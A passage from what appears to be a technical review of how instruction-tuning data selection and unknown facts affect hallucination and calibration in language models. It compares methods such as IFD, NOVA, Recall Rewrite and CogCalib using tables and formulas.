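| Alpaca-GPT4, NOVA 5% | 33.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

At a budget of 5 percent, IFD selection produced longer biographies with a higher share of true claims, but also one or two more false claims in each. NOVA reduced the number of false claims and still added true ones, though fewer than IFD did. IFD selection therefore reduced hallucination if we measure the share of false claims, but increased it if we count them.

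### Less training or better selection

With Si and colleagues' settings, training on 5 percent of the data took roughly 490 steps, compared with 9,750 for the full dataset. Shorter training could itself reduce hallucination, for instance by leaving the model too little time to learn the unfamiliar facts in the data. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a random subset of the same size as a control.

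The results give some reason to suspect that the size of the selected subset affects hallucination. For LLaMA-3-8B, Si and colleagues also tested two other quality filters, and with all four methods biography precision was highest at 5 percent of the data and fell as more was selected. At 15 percent, IFD's advantage over full-data training had disappeared on Alpaca and shrunk to 1 point on Alpaca-GPT4. However, a filter's top-ranked examples could also simply be its best ones, which would produce the same trend.

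*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared filters on general benchmarks instead of hallucination, but its results indicate how much a random control can change the interpretation of such comparisons. Two models that had already had instruction tuning were trained further on Alpaca-GPT4, with results averaged over five random seeds. One model's average score was 64.02 with all the data and 67.24 with 10,000 examples chosen by IFD. But 10,000 random examples gave 66.76, so most of the apparent benefit of IFD came from using less data. For the other model, random selection scored about 1 point below full-data training and IFD scored almost 2 points above it. Using less data can therefore raise or lower scores, and we can't assume which it would do for biographies.

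Two further runs serve as partial controls for NOVA. When Si and colleagues removed both familiarity measures and selected 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT4 by quality alone, biography precision was 43.7, compared with 41.9 for full-data training and 50.5 for NOVA. In another run, they kept both measures but set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the ten answers identical. The first measure is then uninformative, and the second can only be 0 or 1. Precision was 43.6, almost the same as with quality alone. On Alpaca, the temperature-0 run scored 43.2, compared with 50.3 for NOVA with normal sampling.

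NOVA's gain over full-data training is thus unlikely to come from the smaller dataset alone, since other selections of the same size gained much less. But those selections were not random. If high-quality responses contain more unfamiliar facts, as Si and colleagues fear, selecting by quality could cancel part of the benefit that a random subset would show.

Selecting examples by IFD may help somewhat with factual precision, since it scores 46.7 on Alpaca-GPT4, 3 points above selection by quality alone. But a random 5 percent of the data might do just as well.

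### What the quality model and the familiarity measures contribute

Si and colleagues removed or replaced parts of NOVA one at a time, keeping 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT4 each time. They scored biographies for precision and tested general answer quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions.

| Selection | Biography precision | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All data, no selection | 41.9 | 64.3 |
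| NOVA | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Without the spread of answers | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Without the match to the target response | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Without either familiarity measure | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Without the quality model | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Perplexity in place of the spread of answers | 48.4 | 62.2 |

Selecting by familiarity alone gave by far the highest precision on biographies, 55.6, which was 5 points above NOVA, but its answers were by far the worst, losing 16 points on MT-Bench. Si and colleagues present this as a trade-off that the quality model balances. But the high precision may be partly an effect of length. Examples like "Doubtful." teach a model to be brief, and a brief biography tends to contain the safest facts. They don't report the number of claims for this model, so we can't tell whether it stated fewer falsehoods because it avoided claims beyond its knowledge or because it wrote less.

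The same table shows that a quality benchmark can be a poor guide to hallucination. NOVA and the full-data model differ by only 0.3 points on MT-Bench but by almost 9 points in biography precision. Selecting data by quality alone gave the best MT-Bench score but nearly the worst precision.

In the last row, Si and colleagues replaced the spread of the model's own ten answers with their average perplexity, as a measure of how confident the model is about the instruction. This differs from a perplexity filter, which scores the response in the dataset. They kept the match to the target response and the quality model. The result was 48.4, which is 2.1 points below NOVA and only 0.8 above leaving the measure out. Perplexity therefore added little information about what the model knows, even when applied to the model's own words. Si and colleagues argue that a single likelihood score misses differences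 in meaning that the internal vectors preserve. A separate embedding model from OpenAI came closer to NOVA, at 49.8, while counting the words that the answers have in common gave 47.9.

None of these experiments selected whole responses by their own perplexity and then measured factual precision. Likelihood may work better for filtering single claims. In *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), removing the less likely claims from training responses raised a model's factual precision on biographies from 34.1 to 43.1.

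### NOVA on other data

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) tested NOVA as a baseline for their own training method. They used real user questions with responses from DeepSeek-V3, kept NOVA's settings of ten answers and a temperature of 0.7, and replaced its small quality model with an existing, much larger one. Their factual score averages three tests. In one, a checker judges whether the model's output agrees with a reference text. In the other two, the model answers trivia questions with the help of five retrieved passages.

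The results depended on the base model. Compared with full-data training, NOVA raised the factual average from 74.01 to 74.35 on Qwen3-4B and from 72.98 to 74.89 on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 71.47 to 67.15 on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of that loss came from PopQA, a trivia test, where accuracy fell from 58.2 to 50.9 percent.

These tests mostly measure whether a model uses the text it is given, so their results don't contradict the biography results. They do conflict with the original paper's results on FollowRAG, a similar test that also supplies retrieved passages. There, NOVA at 5 percent of Alpaca raised LLaMA-3-8B's score from 39.9 to 44.8. The different quality model or the data could explain the conflict. If DeepSeek-V3's responses are long, few of the base model's own answers will match their meaning exactly, so NOVA's second measure will be near zero for most examples. Xu and colleagues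 did not test IFD or a random subset, so their results, like the original ones, lack those comparisons.

### The overconfidence test

Si and colleagues also claim that NOVA makes models less overconfident about false statements. To test this, they took each model's 15 answers with the lowest factual scores on LongFact's object prompts and calculated the model's average perplexity on them. All the models in this test were trained on data from Alpaca-GPT4. The last column gives the corresponding token confidence, the reciprocal of perplexity.

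| Model | Perplexity on its 15 worst answers | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| IFD, 5% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| NOVA, 5% | 1.42 | 0.70 |

The NOVA model was the least confident in its worst answers, and the IFD model was also less confident than the full-data model. Lower confidence in bad answers is desirable, but this test doesn't measure calibration, because it includes no good answers. A model with a confidence of 0.70 in its bad answers and 0.95 in its good ones would get the same result here as a model with 0.70 in both, although only the first model's confidence would help a user decide what to believe.

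A token confidence of 0.70 doesn't mean a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, so we can't say whether it is too high or too low for these answers. The sample is also very small, with only the 15 worst answers from each model, and these answers may concern different objects and contain different shares of false claims from one model to another.

The size of the training set may again explain part of the result. Si and colleagues tested seven models. The four trained on 5 percent of the data had perplexities from 1.29 to 1.42, so all were less confident than the three trained on all of it, which had perplexities from 1.22 to 1.28. Two of those three were then trained further to reduce hallucination. Longer training on the same kind of text usually raises the probability a model gives to its preferred wording, so training on a random 5 percent might well have lowered confidence too.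 The NOVA model still had a higher perplexity than the other three trained on 5 percent, which suggests that NOVA's choice of examples also had some effect.

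## Experiments that vary how much of the training data the model already knows

NOVA's results fit the idea that unknown facts in training data cause hallucination, but they can't establish it, because NOVA also changes the mix of tasks. A more direct test keeps the prompts, amount of data and training settings fixed, and changes only how many of the facts in the responses the base model already knows. Any change in how many false statements the model makes is then much easier to attribute to the unknown facts. Researchers have run several experiments close to this design, first with one-line trivia answers and later with ordinary instruction data.

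### Short answers to trivia questions

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They used their SliCK labels to build training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Its accuracy on the test fell as the share of Unknown facts rose.

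Most of the harm came late, because the model learned Unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, leaving the Unknown examples out of the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs the model had memorised the whole training set, and the Unknown examples clearly lowered its accuracy. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 epochs.

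Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and *u* is the same share for Unknown examples. Learning Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set is therefore associated with a drop in accuracy of 0.83 percentage points. The equation accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy.

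At the early stopping point, a model trained only on MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6 percent, while one trained only on HighlyKnown facts scored 40.5. The MaybeKnown model did much better on MaybeKnown test questions and equally well on HighlyKnown ones. A filter that kept only the facts a model knows best would lose this benefit.

Later work on longer answers found harm after only three epochs, so ordinary instruction tuning may not be safe even though it often lasts only a few epochs. The results above, which might suggest otherwise, come from one model and one kind of question.

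### Removing unlikely claims from long answers

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on increasing amounts of LFRQA, from 10 to 100 percent of the dataset. LFRQA consists of long answers that people wrote using retrieved documents, and it contains many niche facts. The share of true claims in the trained models' answers fell from 56.5 to 50.2 percent on a test asking for biographies, and from 82.2 to 73.8 percent on WildHalu, which asks about real-world entities in fields such as computing, finance and geography.

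Using more of the dataset also means more training, which could have caused the drop by itself. So Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing unfamiliar claims from the answers. This time, truthfulness rose as they used more of the data, which suggests that the unfamiliar claims caused the drop, not the extra training.

To find unfamiliar claims, they used a measure called claim-conditioned probability. GPT-4o first breaks each answer into separate claims. At each token of a claim, the base model lists the tokens it considers most likely, and a second model judges how each alternative would change the meaning. Some alternatives preserve the meaning, some contradict it, and others merely take the sentence in a different direction. The measure ignores this last group. If $E_t$ is the set of alternatives that preserve the meaning at position *t*, $C_t$ the set that contradict it,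 and $p_i$ the probability of alternative *i*, the uncertainty of a claim *c* is

$$u(c) = 1 - \prod_{t \in c} \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} p_i}{\sum_{i \in E_t} p_i + \sum_{i \in C_t} p_i}$$

Suppose a response describes somebody as a Danish archer. At the last word, the model gives "archer" a probability of 0.3, "bowman" 0.1, "singer" 0.1 and "former" 0.5. Perplexity would use only the 0.3, so the word would count as fairly surprising. Claim-conditioned probability counts "bowman" as agreement and "singer" as disagreement, and ignores "former", which gives (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.8. If the value for "Danish" is 0.9 and the value for every other token is 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. The measure removes some of the effect of wording that makes perplexity a poor guide to knowledge.

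Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar and remove them. GPT-4o then writes a new answer from the claims that remain. Because the cut-off is relative, this method would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model knew nearly everything in the dataset.

Removing unfamiliar claims made the models more truthful but less helpful. GPT-4o, which was told to ignore correctness, judged helpfulness by comparing each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA. The changes in truthfulness and helpfulness both had a p-value of 0.000015, the smallest possible in a one-sided test on 16 pairs. Wu and colleagues' main comparison has 16 pairs (four amounts of LFRQA, two tests, and training with or without LIMA), so truthfulness probably rose and helpfulness probably fell in every pair.

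However, the filtered answers also contained fewer claims than the originals, and GPT-4o had rewritten text that people wrote. Shorter or more uniform training answers could themselves affect truthfulness, and a judge that rewards detail would probably rate them as less helpful.

Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the uncertain claims in each training answer and listing them at the end. Models trained this way gave answers about as truthful and helpful as those of ordinarily trained models, but the lists in their answers did little to warn readers of errors. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims that a list includes and the share of true claims that it leaves out, was between 50.5 and 54.7 percent, where 50 is chance. Even with the best possible cut-off, claim-conditioned probability would have reached only about 62 percent, so a model's uncertainty about a claim only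 weakly predicts whether the claim is true.

### Changing the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues ran the most direct test on realistic instruction data. They used 3,468 prompts and responses from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and Qwen3-4B as the base model. Their method, Recall Rewrite, tests the base model on each claim in a response:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the response into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
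2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini checks whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For example, one response correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The base model answered 27 percent, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times. Recall Rewrite therefore removed the true claim, because it tests whether the model can recall a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

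By this test, Qwen3-4B knew 79.4 percent of the factual claims in this ordinary instruction dataset.

To measure the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They chose which factual claims to keep so that 100, 50 or 0 percent of the kept claims were known. Each trained model answered 500 prompts on each test. The table shows the number of refusals, the number of claims supported by the evidence, and the share of supported claims among those judged true or false.

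| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

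Nearly all the gain in the share of supported claims came from raising the proportion of known claims in the training data from 50 to 100 percent. Going from none to half made almost no difference, whereas the trivia experiment showed a steady linear pattern. Compared with the 50 percent setting, training only on known claims cut the number of unsupported claims in biographies from about 6,500 to 2,500, but it also cut the number of supported ones from 4,268 to 2,679.

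Refusals may explain much of this pattern. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet the models refused 214, 13 and 4 of the biography requests. When the model already knows every factual claim in the training answers, the examples consistently show it answering from what it knows and refusing when it knows too little. Unknown claims make the examples inconsistent, and having half the claims unknown may be enough to stop the model from learning when to refuse.

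A model that refuses the hardest requests will have a higher share of supported claims even if its other answers don't improve. We can separate the effect of refusals from that of better answers in Becker and colleagues' main comparison, between a model trained on the full Recall Rewrite dataset and one trained on the original responses. On biographies, 56.2 percent of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were supported, compared with 36.0 percent of the other model's. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the figures were about 56 and 49 percent. Refusals thus account for about 12 of the 20 points, and better answers for the other 8. On WildHalu, where there were fewer refusals, better answers account for about 5 of the 8 points.

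Many of the refusals were justified. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the model trained on the original responses wrongly described her as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, while the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe the blood-thinning drug Lovenox, although the other model made 21 claims about it, all correct. It also refused requests for jokes and poems, probably because its training data included refusals of similar requests.

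The known-claims experiment did not fully control for the number of claims per training answer, which averaged 16.5 in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from. The gain is unlikely to have come from teaching the model to be brief, since the fully known set had the longest answers. Becker and colleagues used only one base model and one dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

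Even the model trained with no known claims had a share of supported claims 2 to 3 points higher on each test than the model trained on the original responses, although most of the facts in those responses were known. The refusals, the rewriting or the smaller number of examples must therefore have helped too. Comparing a rewritten dataset with its original measures all these effects together with the effect of unknown facts.

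### Training on the model's own answers

If training on unknown facts is the problem, one remedy is to train a model on answers it wrote itself. Becker and colleagues tested this with an existing method called FLAME, again using Qwen3-4B as the base model. For prompts that call for factual knowledge, the base model writes the training answer after seeing a few examples. Becker and colleagues also tested a version that checks these answers against Wikipedia and removes unsupported claims, and a version of Wu and colleagues' filter.

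| Training answers | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Model's own answers | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own answers, checked | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original responses without unlikely claims | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Original responses without unknown claims | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

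Training on the model's own answers produced a slightly lower share of supported claims than training on the original responses. A base model's answers can contain invented details or errors learned in pretraining, and training on them reinforces these mistakes. Checking the claims before training made the same approach useful.

This suggests a risk in methods such as GRAPE, which keep the response to which the target model assigns the highest probability. A model's own answers should be about as likely under that model as training text can be, yet training on them did not protect against false statements. Choosing among curated responses is safer only because curation has already made most of them accurate.

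Likelihood was much more useful for removing individual claims. Wu and colleagues' filter left the number of supported claims in biographies almost unchanged but cut the unsupported ones from about 9,000 to 6,100, with no increase in refusals. The filter achieved a better balance than Recall Rewrite, though its share of supported claims was lower. Some of the gain may again come from rewriting the answers, and the result may not carry over to filters that rank whole responses by perplexity.

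### New facts can interfere with old ones

If unknown facts do harm by disturbing what the model already knows, there are remedies besides filtering. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence of such interference. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93 percent, then fell by 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. There was no such fall when they trained only on known facts.

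They then invented facts about where places are. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. After training on a million invented facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by nearly 40 points with the realistic names and by about 4 with the codes.

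Kaplan and colleagues also tested partly realistic names, made by replacing one or two parts of each realistic name with pieces of code, and these gave intermediate results. They then measured how closely the base model's internal vectors for the invented places resembled those for real cities. The table shows how much accuracy fell after training on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (points) |
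|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain the pattern, they treat the model's memory as a store that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Learning a new fact about subject *j* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

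where η is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for answer *y* and the new fact's answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current predictions, and $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the vectors for the two subjects. The last factor measures how similar the subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too, whereas learning the same about a random code has much less effect on Milan.

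The theory predicts the order of the results in the table but not their size. It implies that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared similarity. Using the similarities in the table, this product is at least 200,000 for a million random codes and at most 10,000 for ten thousand realistic names, yet the realistic names caused more forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative.

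They also argue against the idea that unknown facts mainly teach a model to guess, since a habit of guessing should spread whatever the new places are called. That argument isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to guess about places named with strange codes without changing how it answers questions about cities. Their test also doesn't measure whether the model invents details about unfamiliar subjects, and the changes in refusals that Becker and colleagues found suggest that training data affect how readily a model guesses. Interference and guessing could both contribute to hallucination.

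### Regularisation instead of filtering

If interference is the problem, a developer can limit it during training and keep the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format of the task, and save a frozen copy. They then train on all the data with an added penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities move away from the copy's:

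$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual training loss, the second penalizes the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An alternative is to update only the model's attention layers, which mostly prevents it from learning new facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
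|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With self-distillation, the model kept most of its old knowledge and learned nearly all the new facts. Penalizing changes to the model's weights, rather than its predictions, was much less effective.

Training only on known facts gave the best result in the table, but it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16 percent before training to 4 or 5 percent. Standard training lowered it only to about 14 percent. Like Gekhman and colleagues' results with MaybeKnown facts, this is evidence against a filter that keeps only the facts the model knows best.

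Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 Alpaca examples, testing the model on 229 questions about facts it already knew well. Accuracy was 82 percent before training. Standard training raised it to 87 percent and then lowered it to 79.5, while self-distillation ended at 85 percent and attention-only training at 86. After standard training, the model answered only about six fewer questions correctly than the base model, although this was about 17 fewer than at its peak. Forgetting old facts may therefore be a modest problem for a small model trained on ordinary Alpaca data. On 200 general instructions, self-distillation did about as well as standard training, and attention-only training did slightly worse.

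### From claims to filters

These experiments all select or change data according to what the model knows. None uses IFD or whole-response perplexity, or measures how many unknown claims a high-IFD subset contains. They show that unknown facts can increase hallucination, but an IFD filter would have this effect only if it raised the share of unknown facts in the data. It might lower that share, since it favours stories and other open-ended tasks that may contain few checkable facts.

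The known-claims experiment also provides little evidence about changes of the size a filter might cause. Qwen3-4B already knew 79 percent of the factual claims in the original data. A filter might shift that figure to 70 or 85 percent, both of which fall in the wide gap between the 50 and 100 percent settings. False statements could decrease evenly across that gap, or only when almost no unknown claims remain. In the second case, shifting the share by a few points would hardly change how often the model makes false statements.

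Measuring the share of unknown facts directly would be fairly cheap. Becker and colleagues spent about $41 on GPT-5 mini to identify the known claims in their 3,468 responses. At the same cost per response, testing the top 5 percent of Alpaca by IFD and a random 5 percent would cost about $60, plus the computing time for the base model's answers. The comparison would show whether IFD selects more unknown facts than random selection. Training a model on each subset and checking its claims would show whether any difference affects accuracy.

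## Calibration measured directly, and why it conflicts with the hallucination results

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that the choice of instruction data affects calibration in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA-7B for three epochs on equal-sized samples from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions.

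Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later epochs reversed this. In almost every run, calibration got worse as training went on. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, did much less harm than training the whole model.

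Zhu and colleagues suspect that variety explains the difference between the datasets. Alpaca was generated from only 175 seed tasks, and its responses form dense clusters when plotted by meaning, while OpenAssistant's are spread more evenly. But Zhu and colleagues call this explanation a presumption, and the datasets differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that the model being trained tends to assign higher probability to answers written by a language model than to answers written by people, so the familiar wording of Alpaca's model-written answers could also be the cause.

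An IFD filter tends to keep a less varied set of instructions, and keeping 5 percent of the data cuts the number of training steps twentyfold if the number of epochs stays the same. On this evidence, the loss of variety would hurt calibration and the shorter training would help it.

### Later evidence is mixed

Several later studies find that instruction tuning harms calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares released models on MMLU and finds that the instruction-tuned versions are visibly overconfident, whatever data their developers used. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are also worse calibrated than base models when asked directly for their confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports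 worse calibration after instruction tuning on many measures, but with large differences between models.

Other results are mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting 500 user requests by purpose. ECE was higher for five of the tuned versions and lower for three. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

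*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, with six models and 12 confidence scores. Confidence became worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. This even split may be misleading, because the results for token entropy are almost mirror images of those for token probability (−0.090 and 0.092 for Llama 3.1 on translation, for example). High entropy means low confidence, so the entropy scores probably should have had their sign reversed but didn't. An improvement on one score would then count as a deterioration on the other. By average token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five deteriorations were in mathematics.

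The effect of instruction tuning on calibration therefore depends on the model, the task and the measure. Comparing a tuned model with its base model also doesn't show which training examples caused the effect.

### Mixing known and unknown examples

Wang and colleagues directly varied the share of training examples that the model already knew. They used SliCK to label questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each. They treated HighlyKnown questions as known and Unknown questions as unknown, and left out the two categories in between. They then built six training sets of equal size, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% known examples, and trained Llama3-8B on each.

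ECE rose with the share of known examples. Even raising that share from zero to one fifth made calibration worse. The same trend appeared on questions from ARC-Challenge (another science test) and MathQA, neither of which was in the training data. Accuracy followed no clear trend.

Wang and colleagues found the calibration result again with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when they trained on MathQA. They also found it on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions that they converted from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

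However, these experiments differ from instruction tuning in two ways. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments measure the effect of further training. Each training set also contained only one kind of question, with short answers, whereas Alpaca mixes stories, lists, edits and facts.

### How confidence outruns accuracy

With known examples, the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA levelled off after about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising. With unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together, so the gap between them stayed small.

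The training loss explains why confidence can keep rising. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90, its loss is 0.105 nats. Raising the probability to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.010 nats, although the model's answer stays the same. Training on examples the model already answers correctly therefore continues to reward higher confidence. If that confidence carries over to new questions, the model also becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

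Wang and colleagues found that, on questions from outside the training set, models trained on known examples had average confidence above 85 percent for both right and wrong answers. Training on unknown examples left a clearer gap between the two, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for known examples. A uniform rise in confidence would not have changed AUROC, so it can't fully explain the harm from known examples.

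Deleting known examples did not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25 percent of them, ECE improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. They suggest that the right amount to delete depends on the dataset. Deletion also makes the training set smaller, while the six mixes were all the same size. A data filter deletes examples too, so this inconsistent result may be a better guide to a filter's effects than the smooth trend across the mixes.

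### Penalizing confidence on known examples

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, keeps the known examples but discourages the model from becoming too confident about them. It uses the likelihood threshold described earlier to detect known examples during training, then adds a penalty to their loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} \le t]\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

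$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. The bracket equals 1 if $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is at or below the threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. α sets the strength of the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$.

One form of the penalty is label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct token. Label smoothing lowers the target, to about 0.9 in the multiple-choice experiments, and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. Training then no longer pushes the model's confidence towards 1.

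The table compares ordinary training with the label-smoothing version for Llama3-8B. ECE is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 11.2 | 85.6 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4 | 16.5 | 81.6 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0 | 20.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5 | 14.8 | 84.5 | 4.1 |
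| BoolQ | 90.1 | 9.5 | 90.2 | 2.0 |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of average confidence, which equals accuracy plus ECE when a model is overconfident in every bin. By that estimate, average confidence after ordinary training was between 96 and 99.6 percent on every dataset, even though accuracy ranged from 78 to 90 percent. With CogCalib, average confidence was at most 86 to 92 percent, depending on the dataset.

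Much of the improvement may therefore come from a ceiling on confidence that happens to be close to the models' accuracy. The remaining ECE is largest on the small WinoGrande set, where accuracy was furthest below 90 percent. On psychology questions from MMLU, where the ordinary model was right only 73 percent of the time, ECE fell only to 14.8, from 23.4. Such a ceiling makes average confidence more realistic but doesn't by itself help the model tell right answers from wrong ones, and ECE doesn't measure whether CogCalib also improved that ability.

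The distinction between known and unknown examples still seems to matter for accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to all examples, or to a random selection of the same size, accuracy on the tasks fell. They conclude that the model needs to learn from unknown examples without the penalty. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, however, reports that applying label smoothing to every example in the Tülu 3 instruction dataset reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no effect on accuracy. A developer with a broad instruction dataset may therefore not need to identify the known examples.

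### Fewer errors with worse calibration

Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who found that learning unknown facts makes a model answer other questions less accurately. But a model can make fewer errors and still be worse calibrated. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions and give every answer the same confidence:

| | Right answers | Confidence | Errors | ECE | Brier score |
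|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| Model B | 70 | 0.73 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.211 |

A study of hallucination would favor A, which makes 10 fewer errors, while a study of calibration would favor B, whose confidence is only 0.03 above its accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, favors A. When a model's confidence is constant, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

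where *a* is accuracy and *c* is confidence. Model A's overconfidence adds only 0.0225 to its score, which is less than it gains from being more accurate.

Which model is more useful depends on how people use its confidence. Someone who acts only on answers with confidence above 0.9 would act on 20 false answers from A and would have no answers from B to act on. A's problem looks easier to fix, since replacing every 0.95 with 0.80 would calibrate it perfectly, while B would have to learn more facts. In practice, rescaling may achieve less. Wang and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single number chosen on held-out data, and it reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only from 11.2 to 9.9.

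A similar divergence appears in real models. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. It measured confidence by the likelihood of the answer and by repetition, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the greedy one. The last column gives the share of questions a model could answer with at least 80 percent accuracy if it answered only those where repetition was highest.

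| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition | Answerable at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | PaLM | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| Unambiguous | Flan-PaLM | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.137 | 71.2% |
| Ambiguous | PaLM | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
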